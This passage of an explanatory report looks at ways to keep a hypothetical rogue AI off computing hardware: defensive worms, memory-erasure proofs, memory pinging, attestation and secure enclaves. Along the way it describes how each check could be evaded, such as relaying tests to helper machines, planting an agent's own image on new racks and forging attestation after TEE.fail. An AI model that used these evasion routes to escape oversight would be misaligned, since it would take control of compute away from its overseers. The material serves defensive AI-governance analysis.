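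Both worms multiply at the same rate, so the ratio between them stays roughly constant until no vulnerable computers remain. If the attacker holds *m* machines when the defender starts with *d*, the defender ends up with about *d*/(*d* + *m*) of the total. In the simulation, the defender started with one machine. If the attacker already held 0.01% of the computers, or 30 machines, the defender's share would be 1/31, or about 3%. At 0.1%, or 300 machines, it would fall to about 0.3%.

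The formula also shows how Vermeer's dedicated data centres could help. A defender that started from 30 machines instead of one would get back to an even split, and one that started from 3,000 would save about 99% of the machines. But this assumes that both sides use the same flaw and spread equally fast, and Vermeer's rogue AI may be cleverer than its opponent. The rogue AI would also have spread around the world before anyone released the vermin, so *m* could be very large.

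Releasing the defence automatically at the first sign of trouble would reduce the delay, but Weaver and Ellis point out that the best worm detectors of the time still produced slightly more than one false alarm a day. With automatic release, a single false alarm could be a disaster, because it would put a self-copying program on other people's computers instead of just sending an engineer to check a log.

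### Vigilantes on home devices

In the 2010s, the same contest moved to home routers, security cameras and video recorders, many of which still had their default passwords. A network of hijacked devices under one controller is called a botnet. Criminal groups fight over routers in particular, and the security company Trend Micro describes freely available botnet code that lets one group take devices from another.

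Wifatch was an attempt to use these methods for the owners' benefit. A researcher first noticed it on his own router in 2014, and the security company Symantec (2015) estimated that it had reached tens of thousands of devices. It removed known malicious programs, closed the service it had probably used to enter, and left a message telling owners to change their passwords and update the device. Symantec watched it for months and saw no harmful activity. Resetting a device removed Wifatch, but the device could then be infected again.

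Wifatch could set one type of video recorder to restart every week. Symantec guessed that the software could not defend those recorders properly, and that its author relied on regular restarts to clear out anything malicious. An empty machine that is wiped every week may be safer than one occupied by software that defends it poorly.

Wifatch had back doors that accepted only commands signed with its author's secret key. In answers that Symantec published, the author said that somebody could steal the key or, more likely, find a bug that let anyone in. When asked whether owners should trust the software, the author said of course not and told them to secure their devices.

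The Hajime worm, discovered in October 2016, competed for the same devices as Mirai, a criminal botnet that had launched some of the largest flooding attacks on record. Symantec's *Hajime worm battles Mirai for control of the Internet of Things* (2017) reports that Hajime blocked several of the entry points that Mirai and similar programs used, and displayed a message in which its author claimed to be "just a white hat, securing some systems". Hajime carried no attack software, but its author could open a command line on any infected device.

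Herwig, Harvey and colleagues counted about 40,000 active devices in the worldwide botnet in early 2018, in *Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet*. On 24 March, Hajime's author added a new way of breaking into devices, and within two days the number passed 93,000. It later peaked at nearly 96,000. Nobody knew who Hajime's author was, so the owners of the devices had to hope that this person's intentions were good.

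It is doubtful whether Hajime kept Mirai out. Waylon Grange, the Symantec researcher who wrote the company's report, told the trade publication SC Media that there was "no hard evidence" that Hajime was affecting Mirai. Herwig and colleagues quote figures showing that Mirai shrank from a steady 200,000–300,000 devices in 2016 to about 100,000 in 2017, but the figures do not show that Hajime was the cause.

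Hajime's protection was also temporary at first. Symantec explained that the changes existed only in the device's working memory, so a restart brought back the old password and reopened the entry points. The next worm to find the device could then take it over. Herwig and colleagues measured a median lifetime of about five hours for a Hajime infection and suspected that frequent restarts were the reason, but could not confirm it.

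In late March 2018, Hajime's author added a way for it to start again after a device restarted. The share of infections lasting more than a day rose from 18.3% in a ten-day period before the change to 23.7% in one after it. But Hajime generates a new identifying key each time its main program starts, so a device that restarted and stayed infected would probably have been counted as a new one. The figures therefore don't show how long Hajime stayed on a device.

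BrickerBot, which appeared in 2017, tried to delete or corrupt the files that devices needed to run, so that criminals could not use them. Its author claimed to have disabled more than 10 million devices by the end of that year, but outsiders could not check the number. BrickerBot probably had the most lasting effect of these three programs, because a restart did not repair a badly damaged device, and the owner could not use it either. Doing the same to AI chips would be a small version of burning the GPUs.

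These cases are an imperfect test of Vermeer's idea, because none of the programs was an AI and most of the Windows computers and home devices they infected were far too weak to train a large model. Better software might avoid the network congestion Welchia caused, or recognise a corrupted copy of itself, which the Xerox worm failed to do. But greater intelligence would not give the defender permission to be on the machines, and it would make the software harder to test before release.

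### What the law allows

Weaver and Ellis note that releasing a defensive worm would be a felony in the United States if it infected machines its author had no right to control. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, counts reduced availability of a system as damage, so a worm that only used up processing time could break the law even if it deleted no files. Britain's Computer Misuse Act also makes unauthorised access an offence. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which dozens of countries have joined, requires its members to criminalise intentional access "without right".

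Governments have more legal freedom to access other people's computers. The American anti-hacking statute exempts lawfully authorised work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies, and since December 2016 a federal rule has let one judge approve remote searches of hacked computers in many districts at once. The FBI has used court orders to remove malware from privately owned machines several times since 2021.

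In April of that year, the Justice Department announced that the FBI had removed back doors that hackers had left on hundreds of American computers running Microsoft's Exchange email software. The FBI did not patch the underlying flaw or look for other malicious programs, and it tried to notify the owners. In August 2023 the FBI took control of the communications of Qakbot, a criminal botnet of about 700,000 computers worldwide, and sent out a program that uninstalled the malware. In January 2025 the department announced the removal of a Chinese spying program from about 4,200 computers in the United States.

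In an operation against Chinese state hackers that the US Justice Department made public in January 2024, the FBI came closer to occupying machines. It deleted the hackers' software from hundreds of home and small-office routers and blocked the routers from reconnecting to the botnet. Officials said that the block was temporary and that an owner could undo it by restarting the router, which would then be open to reinfection unless the owner took other precautions. Although the FBI had a court order and the operation had been carefully tested, its protection, like Hajime's, ended when the device restarted.

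These operations are much narrower than digital vermin. Investigators identified a specific malicious program, asked a judge for permission to remove it, and left no software on the machines to guard them afterwards. The program also changed little while they prepared, so they had time to study it. A rogue AI that rewrote itself every day would be harder to describe in a warrant and harder to remove with a tool tested the week before.

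An American warrant also gives the FBI no authority over a computer in Brazil or Iran, two countries where Hajime was especially common. Weaver and Ellis warn that even a government-approved worm is subject to the law of each country where it infects a machine, and that a country that suffered serious damage might treat the worm as an act of war. Vermeer wants options that the United States could use alone and everywhere, but those options have the weakest legal authority.

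### Placing the software before a crisis

Starting early would shift the advantage to the defender. If a defensive program already held 30 machines when an equally fast attacker took its first, the defender would end up with about 97% of the total. If it had closed the flaw on every vulnerable machine in advance, the attacker would have to find another way in. The defender would not need a detector sensitive enough to notice the first 30 infections, and the program's designers could spend months looking for the kind of fault that crashed the Altos.

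Acting before a crisis would also weaken Vermeer's case for breaking in. He can assume powerful hacking software exists because, in his scenario, a rogue AI has already appeared and presumably has it. Before a crisis, somebody would have to develop and spread that software deliberately, and a rogue AI or a criminal might steal it. The legal excuse would be weaker too, because the emergency would not have happened yet.

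The kill switch also matters more when the software is installed in advance. Vermeer could treat recovery as secondary because civilisation might be at stake that week, but software that sat on working computers for years would need regular updates and a reliable way to remove it when it caused trouble. He worried that the rogue AI would find the switch, and here it would have years to look. An expiry date like Welchia's needs no incoming command that an attacker could forge, but the protection might expire just before the attack.

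Most of these difficulties go away if the owner agrees. Weaver and Ellis recommend patch management, in which an owner installs a small program on each machine that receives fixes and security instructions from a central server. It affects only the machines that have it. It can also be faster than a worm, because the server already has a list of the machines and doesn't have to search for them. A separate check can refuse network access to any computer without the required software. Their argument also applies to standing occupation, because anyone with the authority to put a guard on a machine doesn't need one that spreads by breaking in. Patch management does need testing and maintenance, and it cannot reliably rescue a machine that an intruder already controls, because malicious programs often disable it.

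That leaves owners who neglect their machines or refuse. Blaster lasted more than a year although the patch was free and millions of people had downloaded Microsoft's removal tool. Governments could prepare to clean up these machines by drafting warrant applications, testing removal tools on common devices, and agreeing with other countries on who may clean up which machines. Vermeer concludes that coordination before a crisis could create better options than the ones he examined, and that prevention is especially important because reliable tools are lacking.

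Self-spreading software is of little use for occupying new AI hardware before a rival does. A worm can reach a machine only once it is running and connected to a network, and by then the owner's provisioning server has usually determined what the machine runs. To get there first, a defender has to go through the owner, the cloud provider or the manufacturer, and any of them can install the defender's software openly.

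## Filling idle chips with the owner's consent

An owner who has new racks but no work for them yet can let a trusted system fill them, so the system doesn't need to break in. Consent solves the legal problem but leaves a technical one, because the system has to fill both a chip's processing time and its memory, and filling one does little to fill the other. A program that endlessly multiplies the same two small tables keeps the circuits busy but leaves nearly all the memory free, while one that writes random numbers into every free byte and then stops fills the memory but leaves the circuits idle.

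Keeping a chip busy slows a rival program but doesn't keep it out, because programs can share a chip. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) ran a stream of calculation puzzles on an NVIDIA T4, a small data-centre chip, with and without language models running beside them. The puzzles took longer alongside a model that used about 2 gigabytes (GB) of memory, and longer still alongside one that used about 9 GB. A monitor can use such delays to detect that something else is running, but the puzzles didn't stop the models from running.

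Full memory is a firmer barrier, because a training program can't load if random data already occupies the space it needs. A common training method keeps about 16 bytes in memory per weight, so a model with 70 billion weights needs about 1,120 GB, nearly all the memory of four of NVIDIA's latest chips. The program could keep its data in slower storage elsewhere, but it would then run much more slowly.

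### Making way for real jobs

The filler program can easily make room for a legitimate job by pausing and deleting its data. Deciding whose requests should stop it is harder, because it has to let the owner use the chips while still keeping rogue training off them.

By default, an operating system can take memory back from a program that fills it. Linux may halt the program, move its data to disk, or terminate it, according to *Memory Wipes*, a post by the engineer samdorey about filling the memory of AI servers. The remedy is to run the filler inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, and prevent the system from moving its data. If the operating system then needs memory that it can't get, it crashes. But anyone with that much control over a machine could block unapproved programs from starting, without filling anything.

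The owner needs a rule for telling legitimate jobs from others, such as a list of approved users, a signature on each job, or an AI that reads the code. Any such rule is gatekeeping, because it determines which workloads may start. The filler then runs only between approved jobs. An intruder with stolen credentials can displace it by submitting a job, and one with an administrator's powers can stop it directly. The filler obstructs only an intruder who can start a program but can do neither of those things, and gatekeeping would stop that intruder too.

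### Proving that the memory is full

Filling does have one use that gatekeeping lacks. It can provide evidence about a machine to someone who doesn't trust the software on it, such as an inspector or a regulator. Attestation requires trust in the hardware that signs the report. A proof of secure erasure needs no such signature. Perito and Tsudik introduced the idea in 2010, in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, as a way to clear malicious software from small devices such as wireless sensors. The basic version has three steps:

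1. The verifier, the person or machine doing the checking, sends the device a string of random bits as long as its entire writable memory.
2. The device writes the string over everything it holds.
3. The device sends the string back, which it can do only if it stored every bit.

*Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) formally defines erasure as successful if, at some step, the verifier holds a string that is identical to the device's memory and as large as all of its writable memory.

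Returning the whole string doubles the traffic, so Perito and Tsudik had the device return a short checksum instead. The device could calculate an ordinary checksum as the bits arrived, discarding each one after use, so they chose a checksum that needs a secret key and made the last few bits of the string the key. Because the device can't begin the calculation until it has the key, it has to store everything that came before it.

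A verifier can also check a random sample of memory blocks. In the paper's example, a device has 5,120 blocks and malicious code occupies 1% of them. If the verifier checks 512 blocks, the paper's formula gives a 99.4% chance of catching the code (the paper prints 99.94%, which appears to be an error). The chance is lower if the code occupies fewer blocks.

The proof works only if the device can't store the data in a shorter form. If the verifier sent a billion zeros, the device could record "a billion zeros" in a few bytes and use the rest of the space for something else. If a formula generated the data from a short seed, the device could keep the seed and recalculate any part on request. Perito and Tsudik found this weakness in an earlier scheme that filled memory from a seed.

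Sending truly random data to a large machine is slow, however, so researchers have tried to make seeds safe by ensuring that recalculation is too slow to help. The device fills its memory with a long series of values, each a scrambled combination of several earlier ones, so it can't recover a missing value without first recalculating many others. The verifier then asks for values at random locations and sets a deadline.

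Samdorey used a version of this method published by Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (2024). The test machine's main processor could do about 40,900 scrambling steps before the deadline of a thousandth of a second. Recovering a missing value took at least 65,536 steps, so a cheat would answer too late.

This protection takes a lot of computation, because most of the values exist only to make the others hard to recover. Filling 130 gibibytes (about 140 GB) as a single series would have required calculating more than 2,000 values for each one kept and taken about 61 hours. Samdorey split the memory into many smaller series and ran them in parallel. The post estimates from those tests that filling all the working memory in one compute tray of a GB200 rack would take 43 minutes.

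Other designs make different compromises. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) compared seven designs on three small devices and found that none was best in every setting. One design it surveyed guarantees that the device has erased all its memory, but doubling the memory roughly quadruples the work. Another is much faster for large memories but can prove erasure of only 1/32 of the memory. The test devices had less than half a megabyte of memory, so the timings are a poor guide to speeds on AI chips, but the trade-offs are likely to be similar.

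### How long filling takes

Each chip in NVIDIA's Vera Rubin racks has 288 GB of fast memory, the same as the GB300, according to SemiAnalysis. A network link that carries 400 gigabits a second delivers 50 GB a second, so it would take just under 6 seconds to fill one chip's memory with random data. The same link would take about 7 minutes to fill a rack of 72 chips and about 96 minutes to fill 1,000 chips.

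Generating the data on the machines is slower for one rack, but every tray can do it at once, so the time doesn't grow with the size of the cluster. The working time lost depends on how often the owner wants the proof. If a guard demanded a new proof after every job, and each took 43 minutes, the proofs would take up about seven hours on a day with ten jobs.

Disks are much slower to fill. Samdorey's test drive was rated at 4,000 megabytes a second and held that speed for about 12 gibibytes, then slowed sharply. Filling one terabyte took an hour and 35 minutes. At that rate, a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of storage would need about a day, although better drives, or several written in parallel, should shorten this. An owner who wanted frequent proofs would do better to keep the disks in a separate machine and disconnect them during the test.

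### Where data can hide

Perito and Tsudik assumed that the verifier knows how much memory the device has, that nobody has altered the hardware, and that the device gets no outside help during the test. Each assumption is less likely to hold in an AI data centre than on a wireless sensor. Someone could install an undeclared drive. Network switches also have their own memory, and samdorey had not yet worked out how to wipe it.

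Some memory also has to stay unfilled, because the machine needs an operating system and drivers to run the test. Samdorey hopes to keep this below one gibibyte. At 16 bytes a weight, a model trained in that space could have at most 67 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. But the space could easily hold a small malicious program that waits for the test to end and then downloads everything it needs.

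Help from other machines is the most serious problem. Bursuc and colleagues note that a device can trivially defeat these proofs if it can pass the calculation to another machine. They showed that the device doesn't need to be completely isolated as long as its connection to the helper is relatively slow, but AI clusters have very fast connections between machines.

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with AI risk, writes that a server reads its own main memory in roughly 70 to 200 billionths of a second, while fetching data from another server takes one or two millionths. A precise enough clock could measure the difference, but Cankaya knew of no demonstration that a probe on the network could do so. Samdorey's deadline of a thousandth of a second is far too long to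 detect it, since it leaves time for hundreds of trips to a neighbouring machine. Filling one idle rack in a busy cluster therefore proves very little, and the verifier has to fill every connected machine at the same time or unplug the cables between them.

### Memory pinging

A less demanding check is to request, at unpredictable times, pieces of data that a chip is supposed to be holding. Cankaya calls this memory pinging. The chip's memory doesn't have to be full, so the chip can do other work between requests.

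Monfared and colleagues built a version for graphics chips. The verifier places a large block of random data in the chip's own memory. After a random wait of up to two minutes in their tests, it sends a question that the chip can answer quickly only by reading that block. If someone has moved the block to the server's main memory, the data has to come back over a slower connection. If the block is 10 GB and the connection carries 50 GB a second, the answer would arrive about a fifth of a second late, which is easy to detect.

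For standing occupation, the block could be the trusted AI's own weights, which are large, hard to compress, and already in memory if the AI is running. A late or missing answer would suggest that something had pushed the AI out. A correct answer would show only that the weights were still there, and an intruder could still use the remaining memory.

A second chip could also answer in place of the first. Monfared and colleagues propose a partial defence based on rounding errors that differ between chip models. It can detect a substitute of a different model, but not an identical chip, and a data centre may have thousands of identical chips. They describe their measurements as indicators of use and don't claim they are proof.

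### Puzzles that use up processing time

A proof of work shows that a machine has spent processing time, roughly as a proof of erasure shows that it has cleared its memory. Dwork and Naor proposed the idea in 1992 as a defence against junk email, and Bitcoin later made it famous. *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication* (Komargodski, Schen and Weinstein, 2025) describes the standard form. The verifier sends a random string, and the worker has to find a second string so that running the two together through a scrambling function gives a result starting with a set number of zeros. Nobody knows a faster method than trying one string after another, but the verifier can check an answer with a single calculation.

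Each extra zero (in binary) doubles the average number of attempts. With 36 zeros the worker needs about 69 billion attempts, or 69 seconds on a chip that makes a billion a second. A verifier can keep the chip busy indefinitely by continuing to send puzzles of the right difficulty.

Luck makes the timing hard to interpret. Solution times follow an exponential distribution, so about one puzzle in twenty takes more than three times the average, even when the chip is running nothing else. The average of 100 puzzles still varies by around 10%, which could easily hide a job using 5% of the chip. Monfared and colleagues also tried puzzles made of steps that the chip has to carry out in order. The time these take is much more predictable.

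The filler also has to use the special circuits that modern AI chips have for multiplying matrices (tables of numbers), because matrix multiplication accounts for more than 90% of the arithmetic in large language models. Ordinary scrambling puzzles don't use those circuits, so Monfared and colleagues designed puzzles made of matrix multiplications. These puzzles keep the circuits busy but use a lot of power for as long as they run.

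Komargodski and colleagues wanted to avoid this waste by using multiplications that someone already needs as proof of work. The worker adds noise to its two matrices, multiplies the noisy versions, and then removes the noise from the result. A random string from the verifier determines the noise, which has a simple structure, so removing it takes little work compared with the multiplication. The proof depends on the intermediate sums as well as the final answer, which is meant to stop a worker from saving effort by choosing easy matrices. Even multiplying two matrices of zeros should take as long as any other product, although the scheme's security depends partly on a conjecture.

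Proof of useful work suits a cryptocurrency, where it doesn't matter what the miners calculate. It is a poor guard against rogue training, because the worker chooses the matrices. Those matrices could come from an unauthorised training run, which would produce valid proofs. To rule that out, the verifier would have to know what the calculation was for.

### What it costs

Keeping 1,000 chips away from customers for a year would take 8.76 million chip-hours off the rental market. At an assumed price of $3 an hour, that would cost $26.3 million in lost rent, though rental prices differ a lot between chips and contracts.

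Filling idle chips loses the owner rental income only if customers would have rented them. Otherwise, the main cost is electricity. If each chip draws a kilowatt around the clock and power costs 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, 1,000 chips use about $700,000 of electricity a year. Filling only the memory would cost less, since the processors could sit idle once the data was in place.

Cankaya expects owners and governments to accept a checking system only if it costs less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Filling unwanted chips might stay below 10%, but withholding chips that customers want would not. The $26.3 million cost of withholding them would equal 10% of the hardware's price only if each chip cost $263,000, far more than owners pay.

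Useful work that can stop at short notice is a much better way to fill idle chips than junk. Cloud companies already sell spare capacity at a discount, on condition that they can take the machine back within minutes or less. Rented out all year at half the normal price, the 1,000 chips would bring in $13.1 million. Suitable jobs include scientific simulations, searches for software flaws and large batches of non-urgent questions for a language model.

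Interruptions waste little work if a job saves its progress regularly. A job that saves every 30 minutes loses an average of 15 minutes of work per interruption. With one interruption every ten hours, it loses 2.5% of its work, plus the time to reload.

Useful work is harder to check than junk, because an outside verifier doesn't know in advance what the chip should be doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests adding up the work the owner has declared and the verifier has confirmed, then comparing the total with what the chips could have done. If little is left over, there was no room for a large secret training run. But chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so an owner could honestly declare a training run of 10^25 operations when the chips had performed 1.5 times as many. Another owner could use the same explanation to conceal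 a secret job.

Other evidence can narrow the gap. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes sensors outside the chips to check whether declared jobs are running unnecessarily slowly or using more power than they need. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) relies on checking samples of the recorded work afterwards. If enough samples pass, the verifier can be confident that the cluster had no time or spare capacity for anything else. Under this second approach, the owner's ordinary work fills the chips, so no special filler is needed.

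### Compared with switching the chip off

Switching an idle chip off gives most of the protection that filling it does, at almost no cost. It stops every program, clears the working memory and leaves no running operating system to attack. An intruder who controls the management network could turn the chip back on, but that intruder could also remove a filling program. Unplugging the power cable is more secure than either method, because software can't plug it back in.

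Refusing network access is a weaker measure, since a program already on the machine can keep running. But it prevents an outside system from sending in new work and stops the machine from joining others in a large training run. The owner can also still use the machine locally, which isn't possible when the chip is full of random data.

Junk filling is therefore a poor choice for an owner who just wants to keep spare chips out of a rogue AI's reach. Useful filling makes good business sense, but it keeps the chips powered and usually connected, which probably makes them easier to capture than if they were off. Proofs of erasure are worth having when a machine changes hands, or when an inspector wants evidence that nothing large from an earlier job remains in its memory.

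Cankaya also assumes that these proofs will be used on a government that wants to cheat without getting caught, so a good chance of detection is enough to deter it. A commenter on the forum version of the paper, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, pointed out that a misaligned AI may not care about being caught. If the AI needs a cluster for only an hour, a failed memory test won't stop it unless the failure automatically cuts the power.

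## Start-up checks and secure enclaves

An owner can check what software a new machine has started before giving it the passwords, decryption keys and network connections it needs for real work. A machine that fails the check never gets them, so nobody has to notice the failure and react in time. Amazon and Google already run such checks on their own servers, using small programs and dedicated chips that involve no AI.

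### Recording each stage of start-up

A computer starts in stages. A small program built into the hardware loads the firmware, the firmware loads a bootloader, and the bootloader finds and starts the operating system. In measured boot, each stage measures the next before handing over control. Measuring a program means running its file through a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short number called a hash, typically 256 bits long. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash, and a good hash function makes it impractical to find two files with the same hash.

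The machine keeps the result in a special register, usually inside a separate security chip called a Trusted Platform Module. Software can't write a value of its choice into this register. It can only add a measurement, by the rule

new value = hash(old value joined to the measurement)

and the register goes back to zero only when the machine restarts.

An example with three-digit numbers shows how this works. Let the "hash" of a number be its remainder after division by 997. Suppose the genuine firmware, bootloader and operating system have measurements of 412, 077 and 905, and the register starts at 000. Joining 000 to 412 gives 000412, which leaves a remainder of 412. Joining 412 to 077 gives 412077, which leaves 316, and joining 316 to 905 gives 316905, which leaves 856. Now suppose an intruder has altered the bootloader, so that its measurement is 530.

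| Stage | Genuine measurement | Register | Measurement with altered bootloader | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 412 | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| Bootloader | 077 | 316 | 530 | 769 |
| Operating system | 905 | 856 | 905 | 221 |

The final value is 221 instead of 856, although the operating system is the same in both cases.

The genuine firmware measures the altered bootloader before running it, so the register already holds 769 by the time the bootloader could interfere. The bootloader could still submit a false measurement of the operating system, chosen to bring the register back to 856. This is easy with the toy hash, where a measurement of 543 would work. With a real 256-bit hash, the bootloader would have to try about 2^256 measurements, which is far beyond any computer.

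The scheme doesn't measure the first program that runs, which is built into the hardware. If someone has altered that program, it can record normal measurements for everything that follows. Manufacturers therefore put it in memory that nobody can rewrite, or in a separate chip. The program is part of the machine's root of trust.

Measured boot also doesn't block anything. The machine with the altered bootloader starts as usual, and only the number in the register is different. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explains that a related method, Secure Boot, does block altered firmware, because the device runs only firmware that carries the manufacturer's cryptographic signature. Some devices add rollback protection, which rejects old versions. Without it, an intruder could install an old version that has a known flaw but a valid signature.

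### Asking the machine for a signed report

The owner still has to get the register's value off the machine without giving altered software a chance to change it on the way. Attestation does this in five steps:

1. The verifier, usually a server elsewhere in the data centre, sends the machine a random number that it has never used before.
2. The machine's security chip joins this number to the register's value and signs the two together, using a secret key that never leaves the chip.
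3. The verifier checks the signature, and checks a certificate from the manufacturer stating that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
4. The verifier confirms that the random number is the one it sent and compares the register's value with those it accepts.
5. If everything matches, the verifier releases the keys and network access. If not, it refuses them.

The random number stops an altered machine from replaying a report it recorded before the alteration, but not from forwarding the verifier's request to a clean machine and returning that machine's report. The usual defence is for the reporting machine to create a new encryption key and include it in the report. The verifier encrypts its secrets with that key, so only the clean machine can decrypt them.

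Checking only the final value would be impractical on real servers. If a server has ten measured components and the owner accepts three versions of each, there are 3^10, or 59,049, acceptable final values. The machine therefore also sends a log of its individual measurements. The verifier repeats the hashing from the log, confirms that the result matches the signed value, and looks up each entry in a list of 30 approved measurements.

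If an AI agent used the head node to load its own image onto a newly delivered rack, the image would have the wrong measurement, and the verifier would refuse to connect the rack. Each compute tray could still run whatever the agent had loaded, but a tray with four chips and no outside connection couldn't do much. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses a stricter version in which the chips encrypt the links between them. The encrypted links could confirm which chips are working together and, if regulations authorised it, limit how many can do so.

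The weak point is the list of approved measurements. If the agent can add an entry to it, the verifier will accept the agent's image as well as the owner's. An owner worried about insiders or AI agents should keep the list on a separate machine that the head node can't reach, and require two people to approve each change. Updating firmware also changes its measurement, so an administrator who installs an update before adding the new measurement to the list can lock the owner out of the whole cluster.

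### Gatekeepers already in service

Amazon's cloud servers use the Nitro System, which moves networking, storage and management off the main processor and onto separate cards. When the power comes on, Nitro holds the main processor in reset while it checks the motherboard's firmware. After that, all of the server's network traffic and requests to Amazon's storage go through the cards, even when a customer rents a whole server and none of Amazon's software runs on its main processor. Amazon can therefore cut the server off without cooperation from the programs on it. Amazon also says it has given its staff no way to log in to these servers.

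Titan, a chip Google announced in 2017, sits between a server's processor and the memory that stores the firmware. It too prevents the server from starting until it has checked that firmware. Each Titan has its own secret key, which Google registers in a database when the chip is made. Google's other systems can then confirm that a machine belongs to Google and is running approved firmware before sending it any secrets.

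NVIDIA's confidential computing is a mode that customers can turn on to protect their data on the AI chips themselves. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how it works. The graphics chip starts in a confidential state, and the hardware encrypts its connections to the main processor and other graphics chips. The customer's verifier receives one report from the main processor and one from the graphics chip. The graphics chip releases the session keys only after the reports pass, so the customer never sends data to a machine that fails the check.

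All three come close to standing occupation. Nitro and Titan are on the machine from the moment it has power, act before any other software, and stay for as long as the machine is in service. But the rules all three enforce are narrow, and a customer who passes their checks can train any model. Nitro controls firmware, network traffic and storage, Titan controls firmware and identity, and NVIDIA's system controls access to the customer's data.

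None of these mechanisms needs a general AI. A short program is easier to inspect for flaws than an AI, and nobody can talk it into making an exception. A capable AI could be more useful in deciding which software goes on the approved list, by reading each new version and looking for hidden functions. It would have to do that only once per version, and it wouldn't need to occupy any of the machines.

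An owner who wanted a trusted AI on every machine could use attestation to confirm that it was there. Each machine would measure the file containing the AI's weights by hashing it before loading it. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 GB, so a processor that hashes 2 GB a second would need 70 seconds. A correct measurement would prove that the machine had loaded the model the operators had judged safe, but not that their judgment was right.

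### What a valid report leaves out

Attestation identifies the code on a machine but doesn't establish that the code is safe. If the approved operating system has an undiscovered flaw, every machine running it will still pass attestation.

The report also describes the software as it was at launch. If an intruder breaks into the operating system later, the register normally doesn't change, so a new challenge gets the same value with a valid signature. Some systems keep measuring programs as they start, which helps against an intruder who runs a new file but not one who takes over a program already running.

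The larger gap for rogue training is that attestation doesn't reveal what an approved program is doing. Suppose a cluster's approved image contains PyTorch, a widely used training library. One user trains a model to forecast the weather, and another trains one to break into computers. Both machines report the same measurements because the users loaded their training data and settings after start-up, and nothing measured them.

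The owner could extend the measurements to the data and settings. A hash shows whether a dataset is identical to one already examined, but it doesn't reveal what a new one contains. Researchers change their data and settings all the time, so somebody would have to examine each new version. Petrie and Aarne mention two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that are trying to use trusted hardware to produce a credible record of how a model was trained. Such a record would let an inspector trace a suspicious model back to its data, but it would not by itself show that the data was harmless.

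An AI agent that submitted its training run as an ordinary job would pass the start-up checks, so the owner would still need to screen or monitor individual jobs.

### Keeping administrators out

An administrator of an ordinary server can read and change almost anything in its memory. A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a protected area of a processor meant to prevent this. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) writes that enclaves separate three roles: the cloud provider runs the chip, the processor's maker secures it, and the customer controls the data. A bank can then process its customers' records on a server rented from a company it doesn't fully trust with them.

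The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with keys that the server's operating system never has. It can also sign an attestation report about the code inside. Intel's older version, SGX, protects part of a program. Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect entire virtual machines (simulated computers with their own operating systems).

Anyone with an administrator's password can rewrite a resident guard's rules. If the guard ran inside an enclave, an intruder with that password could not edit the rules or copy the guard's keys. But the intruder could still stop the guard, because the server's software controls which programs get processor time. The guard would have to hold something the cluster can't work without, such as the key that admits machines to the network. Stopping the guard would then prevent new machines from joining, which is safe, but a careless administrator could halt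 the business by stopping it accidentally.

### The attacks of 2025

In 2025, university researchers published three attacks that broke secure enclaves with cheap equipment. All three required physical access to the server, because the attacker had to attach a device to its memory.

WireTap, an attack developed at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, broke Intel's SGX on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reported that the researchers used second-hand electronics costing less than $1,000 to extract the key that signs attestation reports. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, puts the time required at under 45 minutes. With the key, the researchers could forge reports that Intel's own checking software accepted. They demonstrated this against four blockchain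 networks, one of which sent its shared secret to their fake enclave on its test network.

Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and two British universities, cost even less, at under 50 euros. According to Intel (2025), it let an attacker read and write SGX-protected memory at will. The attack also worked against AMD's SEV-SNP. The same team had broken AMD's protection a year earlier with about $10 of equipment, and the manufacturers had responded with firmware changes. The new attack defeats those changes as well, according to TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter* (2026), the announcement of a talk on this work.

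*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), published in October, describes the attack that matters most for AI hardware, because it works on servers with the newer DDR5 memory and also affects NVIDIA's system. The team, which was also behind WireTap, spent under $1,000 on equipment, although earlier work had put the price at about $170,000. They took attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines that Intel's system rated as trusted. They also extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's latest server processors.

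They could now forge the main processor's report, which NVIDIA's check relies on along with one from the graphics chip. For the second report, they presented a genuine one from a different computer as their own, so they did not need to break NVIDIA's chip. They then ran work on graphics chips with no enclave protection while passing the check as a properly protected machine.

The weakness is in how current server processors encrypt memory. Until the encryption key changes, the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same result, which leaks information to anyone who can observe the encrypted data. *TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies this as a major cause of both TEE.fail and Battering RAM and says that solving it requires changes to the processor hardware. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it could not fix current processors with an update.

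Intel and AMD replied that they did not design the enclaves to resist these attacks. Intel wrote in its security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research did not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. When Battering RAM appeared, SecurityWeek wrote that neither company seemed concerned, since an attacker needs physical access.

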